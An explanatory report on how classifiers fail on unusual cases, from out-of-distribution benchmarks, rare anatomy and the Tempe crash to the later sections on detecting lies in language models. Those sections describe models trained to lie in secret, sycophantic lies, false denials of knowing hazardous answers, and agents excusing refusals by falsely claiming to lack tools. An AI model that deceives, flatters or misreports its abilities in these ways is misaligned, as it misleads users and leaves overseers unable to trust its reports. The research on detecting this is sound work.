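*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced "full-spectrum" tests, which are based on the first view. A detector must accept known classes even when the pictures look different from the training data, and reject everything else. OpenOOD, a project that compares detectors under common rules, applied this test to ImageNet. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), Zhang, Yang and colleagues added three sets of pictures for detectors to accept: corrupted photographs, artistic versions such as paintings and sketches, and newly collected photographs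 of the same classes.

The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random member a higher familiarity score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 50%. Most detectors lost more than 10 points on the harder non-members when OpenOOD added the changed pictures. Training on deliberately altered pictures helped, raising one detector's AUROC from 61% to 70%.

Recent detectors do better but still lose accuracy. In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) split each picture into parts, label each part, and check whether that combination of labels occurred in training. Their method had the best average of the ten they compared. The table shows its AUROC, in per cent, using DINOv2 features.

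| Non-members to reject | Ordinary members only | Changed members included |
|---|---|---|
| Other ImageNet classes, chosen to be similar (SSB-hard) | 72.1 | 58.3 |
| Hand-checked photographs of other classes (NINCO) | 81.3 | 67.5 |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 97.5 | 90.8 |
| Textures | 94.4 | 86.6 |
| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | 93.5 | 83.9 |
| Average | 87.8 | 77.4 |

When the threshold was set to accept 95% of members, the method wrongly accepted an average of 39% of non-members in the ordinary test and 56% in the full-spectrum test. A competing method that adapts to the test pictures as they arrive reached 73% AUROC on SSB-hard with a different network, but its average was lower. Newer methods are not always better, since a method from 2023 did best in the full-spectrum comparisons in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

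These tests are only a partial guide to atypical members, because the changed pictures differ mainly in image quality, style or source. A detector could accept a painting of a tabby and still reject a photograph of a hairless cat. The study of unseen subtypes comes closer to that case. A threshold on ResNet-50's confidence that flagged 5% of pictures of seen subtypes flagged 12–16% of pictures of unseen ones on the ImageNet and BREEDS tests, and 6% on iNaturalist. Distance-based detectors rated unseen subtypes as slightly more familiar than seen ones, though starting from a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes largely corrected this. A detector of new classes should accept unseen subtypes, but the network then gives little warning when it mislabels them.

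Non-members that closely resemble members are even harder to detect. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found 655 pictures in ImageNet's own validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, under the label "electric ray". With thresholds that accepted 95% of members, every detector they tried accepted at least 51% of these pictures. Over half of the 655 show a close relative of the class on the label, such as a different breed. A dog of an unlisted breed is a non-member if the labels are breeds, but an unseen subtype if the label is "dog". The right response to a photograph therefore depends on the list of labels as well as the picture.

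Broader training does not remove the problem. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested three CLIP-based detectors on specialised pictures of almonds and concluded that models like CLIP are not a universal solution, because they fail on specialised material outside their training data.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

If a system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, it can pass them to a person and answer the rest. To do this, the order of its confidences matters more than their exact values. On the 25 ImageNet categories, a correct answer from ResNet-50 had higher confidence than a wrong one 93% of the time for seen subtypes and 78% of the time for unseen ones. Averaged over all possible confidence cut-offs, the error rate among the answers the network kept rose from 1.1% for seen subtypes to 19.6% for unseen ones. Temperature scaling helps little because it largely preserves the order.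 Adding "unsure" to the possible answers is not enough either, since medical models, for example, rarely choose it.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures show unseen subtypes, and that a system flags 5% of the ordinary pictures and 14% of the unusual ones, as in the ImageNet and BREEDS tests. A person would then review 495 ordinary pictures and 14 unusual ones, and the system would label the other 86 unusual ones. A stricter threshold would send the person more unusual pictures but also more ordinary ones. Flagging every unfamiliar picture would also make no use of any ability the network has to label new subtypes. Zhang and colleagues at OpenOOD make a similar objection to detectors that reject changed pictures of known classes.

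People cannot always classify the cases they are given. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked trained annotators to examine 2,597 ImageNet pictures that an earlier team had marked as "uncertain" or as belonging to no class. The annotators could not agree on a definite answer for 37.7% of them, even with an AI-written description, a reverse image search and examples of similar classes. Of the 474 pictures the earlier team had marked as belonging to no class, 41.6% did show one of ImageNet's classes. These were some of the hardest pictures in the collection, and people would do far better on a clear photograph of a hairless cat.

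To decide whether to label a lion "cat", the person also needs to know what the label is for. Developers can then add the labelled lion to the training data. This only works if the network refers the case to a person, and it probably will not if it is 95% confident that the lion is a dog.

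## Medical images and road traffic

### Patients with unusual anatomy

About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, which forms when the two kidneys fuse at their lower ends, and about one in 10,000 has organs arranged as a mirror image of the usual layout. Such conditions are individually rare but together affect a substantial share of patients. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdversarialAnatomyBench, a test with 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. The images include X-rays, ultrasound images, CT and MRI scans, and ordinary photographs.

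The 34 questions are simple, such as how many kidneys the image shows or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. For every image of rare anatomy, the correct answer differs from the usual one. The design resembles the tests with edited images, but these images show real patients, so nobody can dismiss them as tricks.

The 25 vision-language models averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. The table gives percentages for some of the models and for three medical students with little radiology experience.

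| | Correct, typical anatomy | Correct, rare anatomy | Usual answer given for rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.9 | 43.9 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| MedGemma 4B, a medical model | 69.9 | 33.0 | 44.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1 | 26.0 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9 | 25.0 | 71.0 |
| Medical students (average) | 91.2 | 83.0 | 11.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of all the models on typical anatomy but below average on rare anatomy. When a patient had one fused kidney, the models reported two kidneys in 96% of cases, and when a hand had more than five fingers, they reported five in 74%. As with the five-legged dogs, the models' priors seem to have outweighed the pictures, though Mayer and colleagues think poor visual representations may also have contributed.

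The obvious remedies did little to improve accuracy on rare anatomy. In the open Qwen3-VL family, increasing model size from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy from 71.0% to 78.0% on typical anatomy but only from 25.0% to 25.9% on rare anatomy. Giving three leading models more time to reason changed their accuracy on rare anatomy by no more than four points. A prompt that mentioned the possibility of rare anatomy improved seven of eight models by 4 to 14 points and made the eighth worse. When Mayer and colleagues let leading models answer "unsure", they did so for 2.5% of the rare images and 3.1% of the typical ones, so these answers did not help identify the difficult cases.

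Mayer and colleagues also asked the models whether anything in the image was atypical. The models said yes to most images of both kinds. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it named the relevant abnormality in only 34.1% of the rare images that it had called atypical. (Some of the "typical" images may have contained other abnormalities, so not all of the false alarms were necessarily false.)

In a small additional test, three models chose between ways of managing a patient and did better on rare anatomy than on typical anatomy, apparently because they tended to choose the more cautious option. That option was right for the unusual patients and wrong for the ordinary ones. The models' overall accuracy was close to that of a rule that ignores the image. A good score on rare cases can therefore result from indiscriminate caution, and a tester has to include ordinary cases to notice this.

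The main test has several limits. With 100 rare images, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's score runs from 38% to 50%, and only four of the rare images concern the side of the heart. The models saw a single slice of each CT or MRI scan, whereas a radiologist would look through the whole scan. All 25 were vision-language models, four of them specialised in medicine. The test included no programs trained only to find or outline a particular organ, which might do much better or fail in other ways. The commercial models all date from 2025, and newer ones may rely less on their priors, as the results on the WHOOPS pictures suggest. Mayer and colleagues also acknowledge that miscounting kidneys does not directly show that a model would harm a patient's care.

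A hospital that tested GPT-5 on its own patients might not notice the weakness. If one image in 100 showed rare anatomy and the scores in the table held, overall accuracy would be 79.5%, compared with 79.9% if every patient were typical.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification occurs when one label covers several subtypes that the data do not distinguish, so nobody can tell from the labels that a model does badly on one of them.

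Their most worrying example concerns collapsed lungs. The network was trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labeled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed belonged to patients without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded whether a drain was present for each collapsed lung in the test set.

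About 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The network's AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. Its positive predictions were correct 90% of the time for patients with drains and 60% of the time for those without.

The drain is a particularly bad shortcut because a patient who has one has already been diagnosed and treated, while an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The network was therefore worst at finding the patients who most needed it. Untreated cases were unusual in this collection, but they are the norm in an emergency department, where doctors are looking for collapsed lungs that nobody has found yet. A hospital using the network there should expect performance closer to the 77% than to the advertised 87%.

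A network for detecting hip fractures is a less extreme example. It detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of those across the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of those the radiologist classed as subtle. Fractures across the neck of the thigh bone made up 13% of the total but, by these figures, about seven of the twelve the network missed.

Poor performance on a subtype is not always dangerous. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also trained a network to sort X-rays of bones and joints into normal and abnormal. Its AUROC was 91% overall but 76% for degenerative joint disease. This was partly due to inaccurate labels. Only 60% of these cases were labelled abnormal, probably because radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. The researchers doubt that the errors would matter much, because the disease is rarely urgent.

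The paper describes three ways to look for hidden subtypes, none of which is complete. Experts can list the subtypes in advance and label the test pictures, but they will miss any they don't think of. A reviewer can search the model's errors for patterns, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare one. A program can sort the pictures into clusters by the network's internal vectors and compare error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 84% of the pictures in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error one. For the bone and joint X-rays, the clusters hardly separated the subtypes.

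Hospitals often lack the information to check even the subtypes they suspect. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter to patients do not always follow the attributes developers have recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that some failures depend on image characteristics that clinical records do not include. It also notes that out-of-distribution detectors can miss subtle differences in how a hospital took the image.

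### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The classifier in a self-driving car labels the same object repeatedly as the car approaches it, and other software uses each label to predict what the object will do. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses the car's records to reconstruct its decisions.

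The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
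| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and not moving, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from the usual goal of objects with that label. For example, the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along it. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated the woman as a new object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up a new history of positions, it combined that history with the wrong goal and predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

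The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for the first second, because a false alarm could otherwise cause a violent manoeuvre. After that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision with the braking it was permitted, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

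The labels were certainly wrong, and someone pushing a bicycle is a plausible example of an atypical pedestrian. But the NTSB traces the failure to where she was crossing rather than to the bicycle. She was away from a crosswalk, and the design did not allow for that. The software could identify pedestrians outside crosswalks, but it did not assign them the goal of crossing the road, and it predicted that they would cross only if it had labelled them as pedestrians continuously.

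Even with the wrong labels, a different design could probably have prevented the collision. The software limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 miles per hour (about 20 metres per second) needs roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in about 2.1 seconds without braking. The car could have stopped in time if the software had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions and recognised by 2.5 seconds before impact that she was crossing, but 1.2 seconds before impact was too late. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when a collision is unavoidable.

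The operator in the driver's seat also failed to watch the road. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards where her phone was, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB gives her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and says that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, the pedestrian's behaviour, and weak state oversight as contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the manufacturer's built-in emergency braking.

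The case was also foreseeable. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met people crossing between junctions. The crash is therefore weak evidence about where networks place the boundary of "pedestrian", but it shows how a system can turn an uncertain label into a fatal error. A safer rule would have been to avoid any object moving into the car's path, whatever its label.

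### School buses, police officers and smoke

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, began investigating the driverless taxis of Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, after one of them drove past a school bus with its stop arm extended. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, which the bus signals with flashing red lights and an arm that swings out from its side.

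The cars had detected the buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The usual response to a priority vehicle is wrong for a school bus with its stop arm out. This is the same kind of error as correctly identifying a three-legged dog as a dog but assuming that it has four legs, although the recall report does not say how much of the software was learned and how much was written by hand.

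Waymo updated all the cars in November 2025, but the incidents continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one of them, in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Referring a doubtful case to a person is what a system should do, but the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

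In November 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a further inquiry into what it calls a large number of reported incidents. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

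Regulators and companies have reported trouble with other unusual scenes and road users:

- Waymo issued two more recalls in November 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then blocked the officer from view. California had already barred the cars from its freeways after several entered active construction zones, and Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, mentions one that tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.
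- The cars of Zoox, another driverless taxi company, could lose track of a person lying right beside them when stopped or barely moving, and then drive off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes this as a risk in "certain rare scenarios".
- Zoox software released from April 2026 sometimes failed to detect heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

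In a letter about driverless cars in general, the NHTSA complains of "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. It says cars have driven into active emergency scenes and failed to recognise flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

Stopping hard for anything unfamiliar would not solve the problem. The NHTSA also investigated sudden braking by Zoox cars and found that the cars had contributed to four collisions. Each involved someone without a vehicle body to protect them, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

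These cases have different causes. The smoke recall involved a failure of detection, the school-bus recall involved a mistaken prediction about a bus that the car had detected, and the Austin incident involved a human mistake. Counting all of them as failures to recognise atypical members would exaggerate the evidence against learned categories. Investigators can distinguish these causes because they can reconstruct each step from the car's records, but a benchmark score usually does not provide enough information to do so.

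### Incident counts and error rates

Incident reports rarely show how often a failure occurs. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the school-bus problem between 25 September and 14 November 2025. The NHTSA says the company's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, which gives roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. But few of those miles were near a stopped school bus. The citation rate would be about 1.2% per encounter if the cars met 1,000 stopped buses in those seven weeks, but about 0.01% if they met 100,000. The published findings do not give the number of encounters.

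Citations also miss some violations, and the number detected depends on who or what is monitoring the road. The bus in Austin had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arm, but a mistake beside an ordinary delivery van would not be recorded this way.

A fair judgement also requires comparing the cars with human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin, so human drivers evidently make this error too. Waymo says that its cars have far fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. That could be true even if the cars were worse than people around school buses, just as the X-ray network did well on average but badly on untreated patients.

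Benchmarks have the opposite weakness. AdversarialAnatomyBench gives an error rate for rare anatomy but, like ImageNet-A, does not show how common the difficult cases are. The expected number of errors in practice is the error rate multiplied by the number of such cases. About 20 in 10,000 patients should have a horseshoe kidney. If models reported two kidneys in 96% of these cases, as they did in the benchmark, they would be wrong about 19 of the 20. They could still count the kidneys correctly in more than 99% of all patients, provided they counted typical kidneys reliably.

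The harm from those 19 errors would depend on how the doctor uses the answer. A surgeon planning a kidney operation would need to know that the kidneys are joined, while a doctor looking for a broken rib on the same scan might not.

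## Abstract categories: deception, harm and human values

A radiologist can settle whether a patient has one kidney or two by looking through the whole scan, but there is no comparable check for whether a flattering reply is deceptive or a piece of advice is harmful. Developers who want language models to behave safely still need systems that recognise deception, harm and what people want, and they supply these categories in several ways.

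### How the categories enter a system

Many developers use a reward model, a network that scores replies and so steers the training of another model. People compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one, for example the more helpful or the less harmful. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, give the usual formula for learning from such choices:

p(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

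where r is the reward model's score. If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the predicted probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the choices people actually made. Nobody has to define harm, so the learned category is whatever features of a reply happen to lower its score.

A developer can also train a classifier on texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, as with pictures of cats and dogs. Probes use a model's internal activity instead of its text. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common method. They present a factual statement to a language model as its own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They then train a linear classifier to tell from the internal activity which instruction the model received.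 They leave out the last five tokens (word pieces) of each statement so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

The simplest method is to tell a language model to be honest or to avoid harm. The developer provides no examples, so the category is whatever the model learned to associate with those words in earlier training.

### What counts as a lie

Someone testing a cat classifier can decide that "cat" means house cats and ask a zoologist about any doubtful animal. Researchers who test lie detectors commonly define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, so they also have to know what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise, and it might instead have come to believe the claim or be producing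 the words as a reflex. The three researchers examined seven families of models that others had trained to misbehave in secret. For most of the models, they found little evidence of the beliefs that would make the false statements lies.

They therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning. One treats every user as a woman. When a user asks it to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it uses the feminine form, and its reasoning cites the user's sex. When a user asks directly what it knows about their sex, it denies having any information. This contradiction is good evidence of a lie, but Cooney and colleagues point out that showing a model believes the opposite of what it states is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose.

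Role-play is also hard to label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs. They count the false answers as lies because the same model contradicts them when it answers as an ordinary assistant, and because false answers can mislead users whatever their cause. Cooney and colleagues warn that a model given such a prompt may sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case it isn't lying. As with the lion, whether to include role-play depends on what the label is for. Someone protecting readers from false claims should include it, while someone investigating whether a model hides things from its developers might leave it out.

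Even a clear lie can have exactly the same wording as an honest answer. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied replies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B replied with only "I do not know the answer" 190 times. Of these replies, 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

### Probes trained on plain lies

Probes can seem very general when the test is easy. *Rift* (2026) reports that, in a small language model, a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies on every topic came from the same prompt template, and the paper notes that the probe may have learned the template.

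Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth as well as the topic. They trained probes on statements that are true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. They asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, then asked again after introducing the user as, for example, a mathematician with a PhD who believed a particular answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer. The probes' AUROC on these cases was about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

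The probes did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. This second failure depends partly on the definition of a lie. Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie if the user expected a false one, but many people would not.

von Klinski and colleagues looked for the shortcuts behind such failures. Probes often learn from examples in which the model either follows an instruction to lie or answers honestly, so a probe can succeed by detecting something about instructions. The researchers built a test that sets truth against obedience. The model must answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is true but disobeys, and "[11]", which is false but obeys. They also took the true and false answers from the role-play experiment and placed both after the instruction to play the character, so that the instruction no longer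 gave the label away. The table gives AUROC for some of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B. A score below 0.5 means that a probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Role-play, original instructions | Role-play, same instructions for both answers | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
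| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| About 130,000 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements, some with orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The researchers built the last probe themselves and designed its training data to break the link between truth and obedience, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its role-play results are better evidence, because its training included no such characters. But other shortcuts probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the study's shortcut tests but only 0.17 on role-play with the same instructions for both answers.

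Training a probe on more examples of one kind of lie does not make it reliable at detecting other kinds. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained probes on four language models, using replies the models gave when instructed to deceive. With the most data and full access to the model's layers, AUROC averaged 0.99 on new lies of this kind and 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose. Beyond about 560 training examples, scores on the familiar kind kept rising while scores on the other kinds fell slightly, by 0.02 or 0.03.

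Lies that come from training are even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that use a model's internal activity or the probabilities it gives to words. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was 0.81–0.85 on models prompted to lie, but only 0.50–0.65 on the 13 specially trained models. A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning reveals their beliefs. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. The failure on trained-in lies therefore doesn't mean that detection gets worse as models improve.

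Comparing lies with identically worded honest denials tests whether a detector can pick up anything beyond wording. Al Zami and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus write 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They put the same denial after every question, so it was a lie in the first set and honest in the second, and took the difference in average internal activity between the sets. Used as a detector, this difference separated the lies from the honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. A model's activity can therefore carry some information about whether a denial is true, but the same method doesn't extract it from every model.

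One response is to use specialised detectors instead of a general one. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and exaggeration, and trained a probe for each. Averaged over ten test sets, an all-purpose probe scored 0.69, and choosing the best probe for each set raised this to 0.80. For lies told under pressure about known facts, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.70. The researchers chose the best probes after seeing the test results, so 0.80 is an upper limit. They recommend that organisations use a probe matched to the kind of deception they are most worried about. This is sensible for a known danger, but it offers little protection against kinds of deception that nobody has listed.

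### Reward models on unfamiliar tasks

Le and colleagues ran a version of the held-out subtype test on reward models. They trained models on one of three collections of choices about helpfulness and tested them on the other two, then did the same with three collections about harmlessness. Most of their models learned from labels that a weaker model had produced. On the unfamiliar collections, their best method fell 5.5 percentage points short of a model trained with correct labels. The weaker labels accounted for only 0.2 of those points, and the change of collection accounted for the rest. Some of that remainder may not be error, because the collections differ in their annotators' instructions and preferences, so a reward model that learned one group's idea of a helpful answer can be marked wrong where another group's idea differs.

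*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gave reward models four replies to each request, written in different styles, and tested whether they could pick the one that suited a particular user's preference. The best of the 24 models chose correctly 49% of the time.

High scores on a familiar test can also mislead. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that leading reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, then a popular test. On RM-Bench, which covers similar subjects, the best reached 70%. Some of RewardBench's "correct" answers were based on GPT-4's judgments, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. RM-Bench is also harder by design, so not all of the gap is a failure to generalise. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a more controlled comparison, in which replacing some words in the replies with random ones lowered a reward model's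 accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%, and translating the requests lowered it to 70.3%.

The largest differences appear in tasks where a model acts as an agent, using software tools over many steps. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked evaluators which of two complete records of such work was better. The best evaluator averaged 70% correct over seven kinds of comparison, where guessing gives 50%. In judging whether an agent had rightly refused a harmful request, six open reward models that score each record got 49–59% right, while GPT-5, which compared the two records, got 85%. There were only 51 such pairs, so an accuracy of 55% could be off by 14 points either way, but GPT-5's lead is too large to be chance.

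The errors suggest what the evaluators had learned instead of the intended category. They often preferred an agent that excused itself by claiming to lack the right tools over one that refused on principle. They sometimes overlooked a harmful last step after many harmless ones. They also seemed to treat effort as help, since they tended to reward agents that used tools on tasks that needed none.

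### Features that stay silent on particular members

A probe needs labelled examples. To find categories inside a model without labels, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Training penalises the autoencoder for every feature it activates, which encourages features that a person can name.

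In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested such features on the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. One feature seemed to track words beginning with S but did not activate on "short". A second feature, specific to the word "short", encoded its first letter instead, an effect they call feature absorption.

An example shows why the penalty causes this. Suppose a model represents every cat with a vector c of length 1, and adds a second vector h, also of length 1 and at right angles to c, if the cat is hairless. An autoencoder could activate a "cat" feature for every cat and add a "hairless" feature where needed. The penalty for a hairless cat would be 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing along c + h represents the same cat with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. To get the lower penalty, the autoencoder must keep the "cat" feature inactive on hairless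 cats, which it can do by taking the dot product of its input with c − h. This gives 1 for an ordinary cat and 1 − 1 = 0 for a hairless one. Someone who looked through the pictures that activate the "cat" feature would find only cats and might conclude that the feature covers all cats.

The missing members need not be rare or odd. "Short" is a common word, and a subtype must be distinctive enough to have its own feature before that feature can absorb anything. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the autoencoder's size or the strength of the penalty did not remove the problem. Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reduced it with "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which arrange features in nested groups and require the small groups to describe the activity on their own. But Chanin and two other colleagues showed in *Feature Hedging* (2025) that small groups tend to blend features that often occur together.

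By the same logic, a "deception" feature could fail to activate on flattery if flattery had its own feature. This is harder to check than the first-letter case because no complete list of deceptive texts exists.

### Armstrong's case for rival extensions

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, recreated an old story, probably untrue, about a Pentagon tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather. They trained a classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests without tanks on dark days. It separated these perfectly, but on pictures where brightness was no longer linked to tanks, it ranked many empty forests as tanks. Their program then searched for another feature that fit the same labels, trained a second classifier on it, and picked out the new pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed most. A person could tell from two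 of these pictures which classifier used the intended feature.

In the lion example, "face + 2 × size" and "2 × face + size" are rival extensions of this kind, and one labelled lion is enough to distinguish them. The "(13)" and "[11]" test likewise distinguishes "states a falsehood" from "obeys an instruction", but researchers had to think of the second possibility themselves. A program that found such rivals automatically would be very useful, but the post doesn't explain how the search works, and in its only demonstration the second hypothesis is easy to recognise.

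Stuart Armstrong, one of the three authors, thinks the need is greatest for values. A system can test a factual concept by its predictions and drop it if it stops being useful. It might predict events well without the concept of a human being, but dropping that concept from its values would be dangerous. Nor can any prediction show that it has extended "harm" correctly. In his view, neither definitions nor training examples fix what a value covers in an environment unlike the one they came from. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the same gap exists for unlabelled data in general. Armstrong thinks a system should therefore generate several extensions and notice when they conflict. This doesn't close the gap, because someone still has to choose between them, but it shows where a choice is necessary.

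### Carlsmith on extending concepts

Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* considers cases where, unlike with tank detectors, nobody can choose at a glance between ways of extending a concept. Carlsmith, a philosopher, works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. The essay treats a large part of philosophy as extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. Philosophers propose a principle, compare it with their intuitions about particular cases, and revise whichever seems weaker until the two fit.

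For some concepts, this process may have no objectively correct result. Carlsmith's example is whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. People who start from the same moral practices could extend them differently and still care a great deal about extending them in ways they would endorse after reflection. An AI system would then need to be both able and disposed to extend concepts as people would. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability and thinks the disposition is the main difficulty.

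Manipulation is the essay's main example. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it is much less clear whether emotional rhetoric is. A system that can predict people's reactions far better than any teacher or advertiser would constantly meet cases that people have never had to settle. Often it couldn't just ask, because the case might be too complicated to explain, there might be too little time, or the person's answer might depend on how the system put the question, so that asking would itself raise the issue of manipulation.

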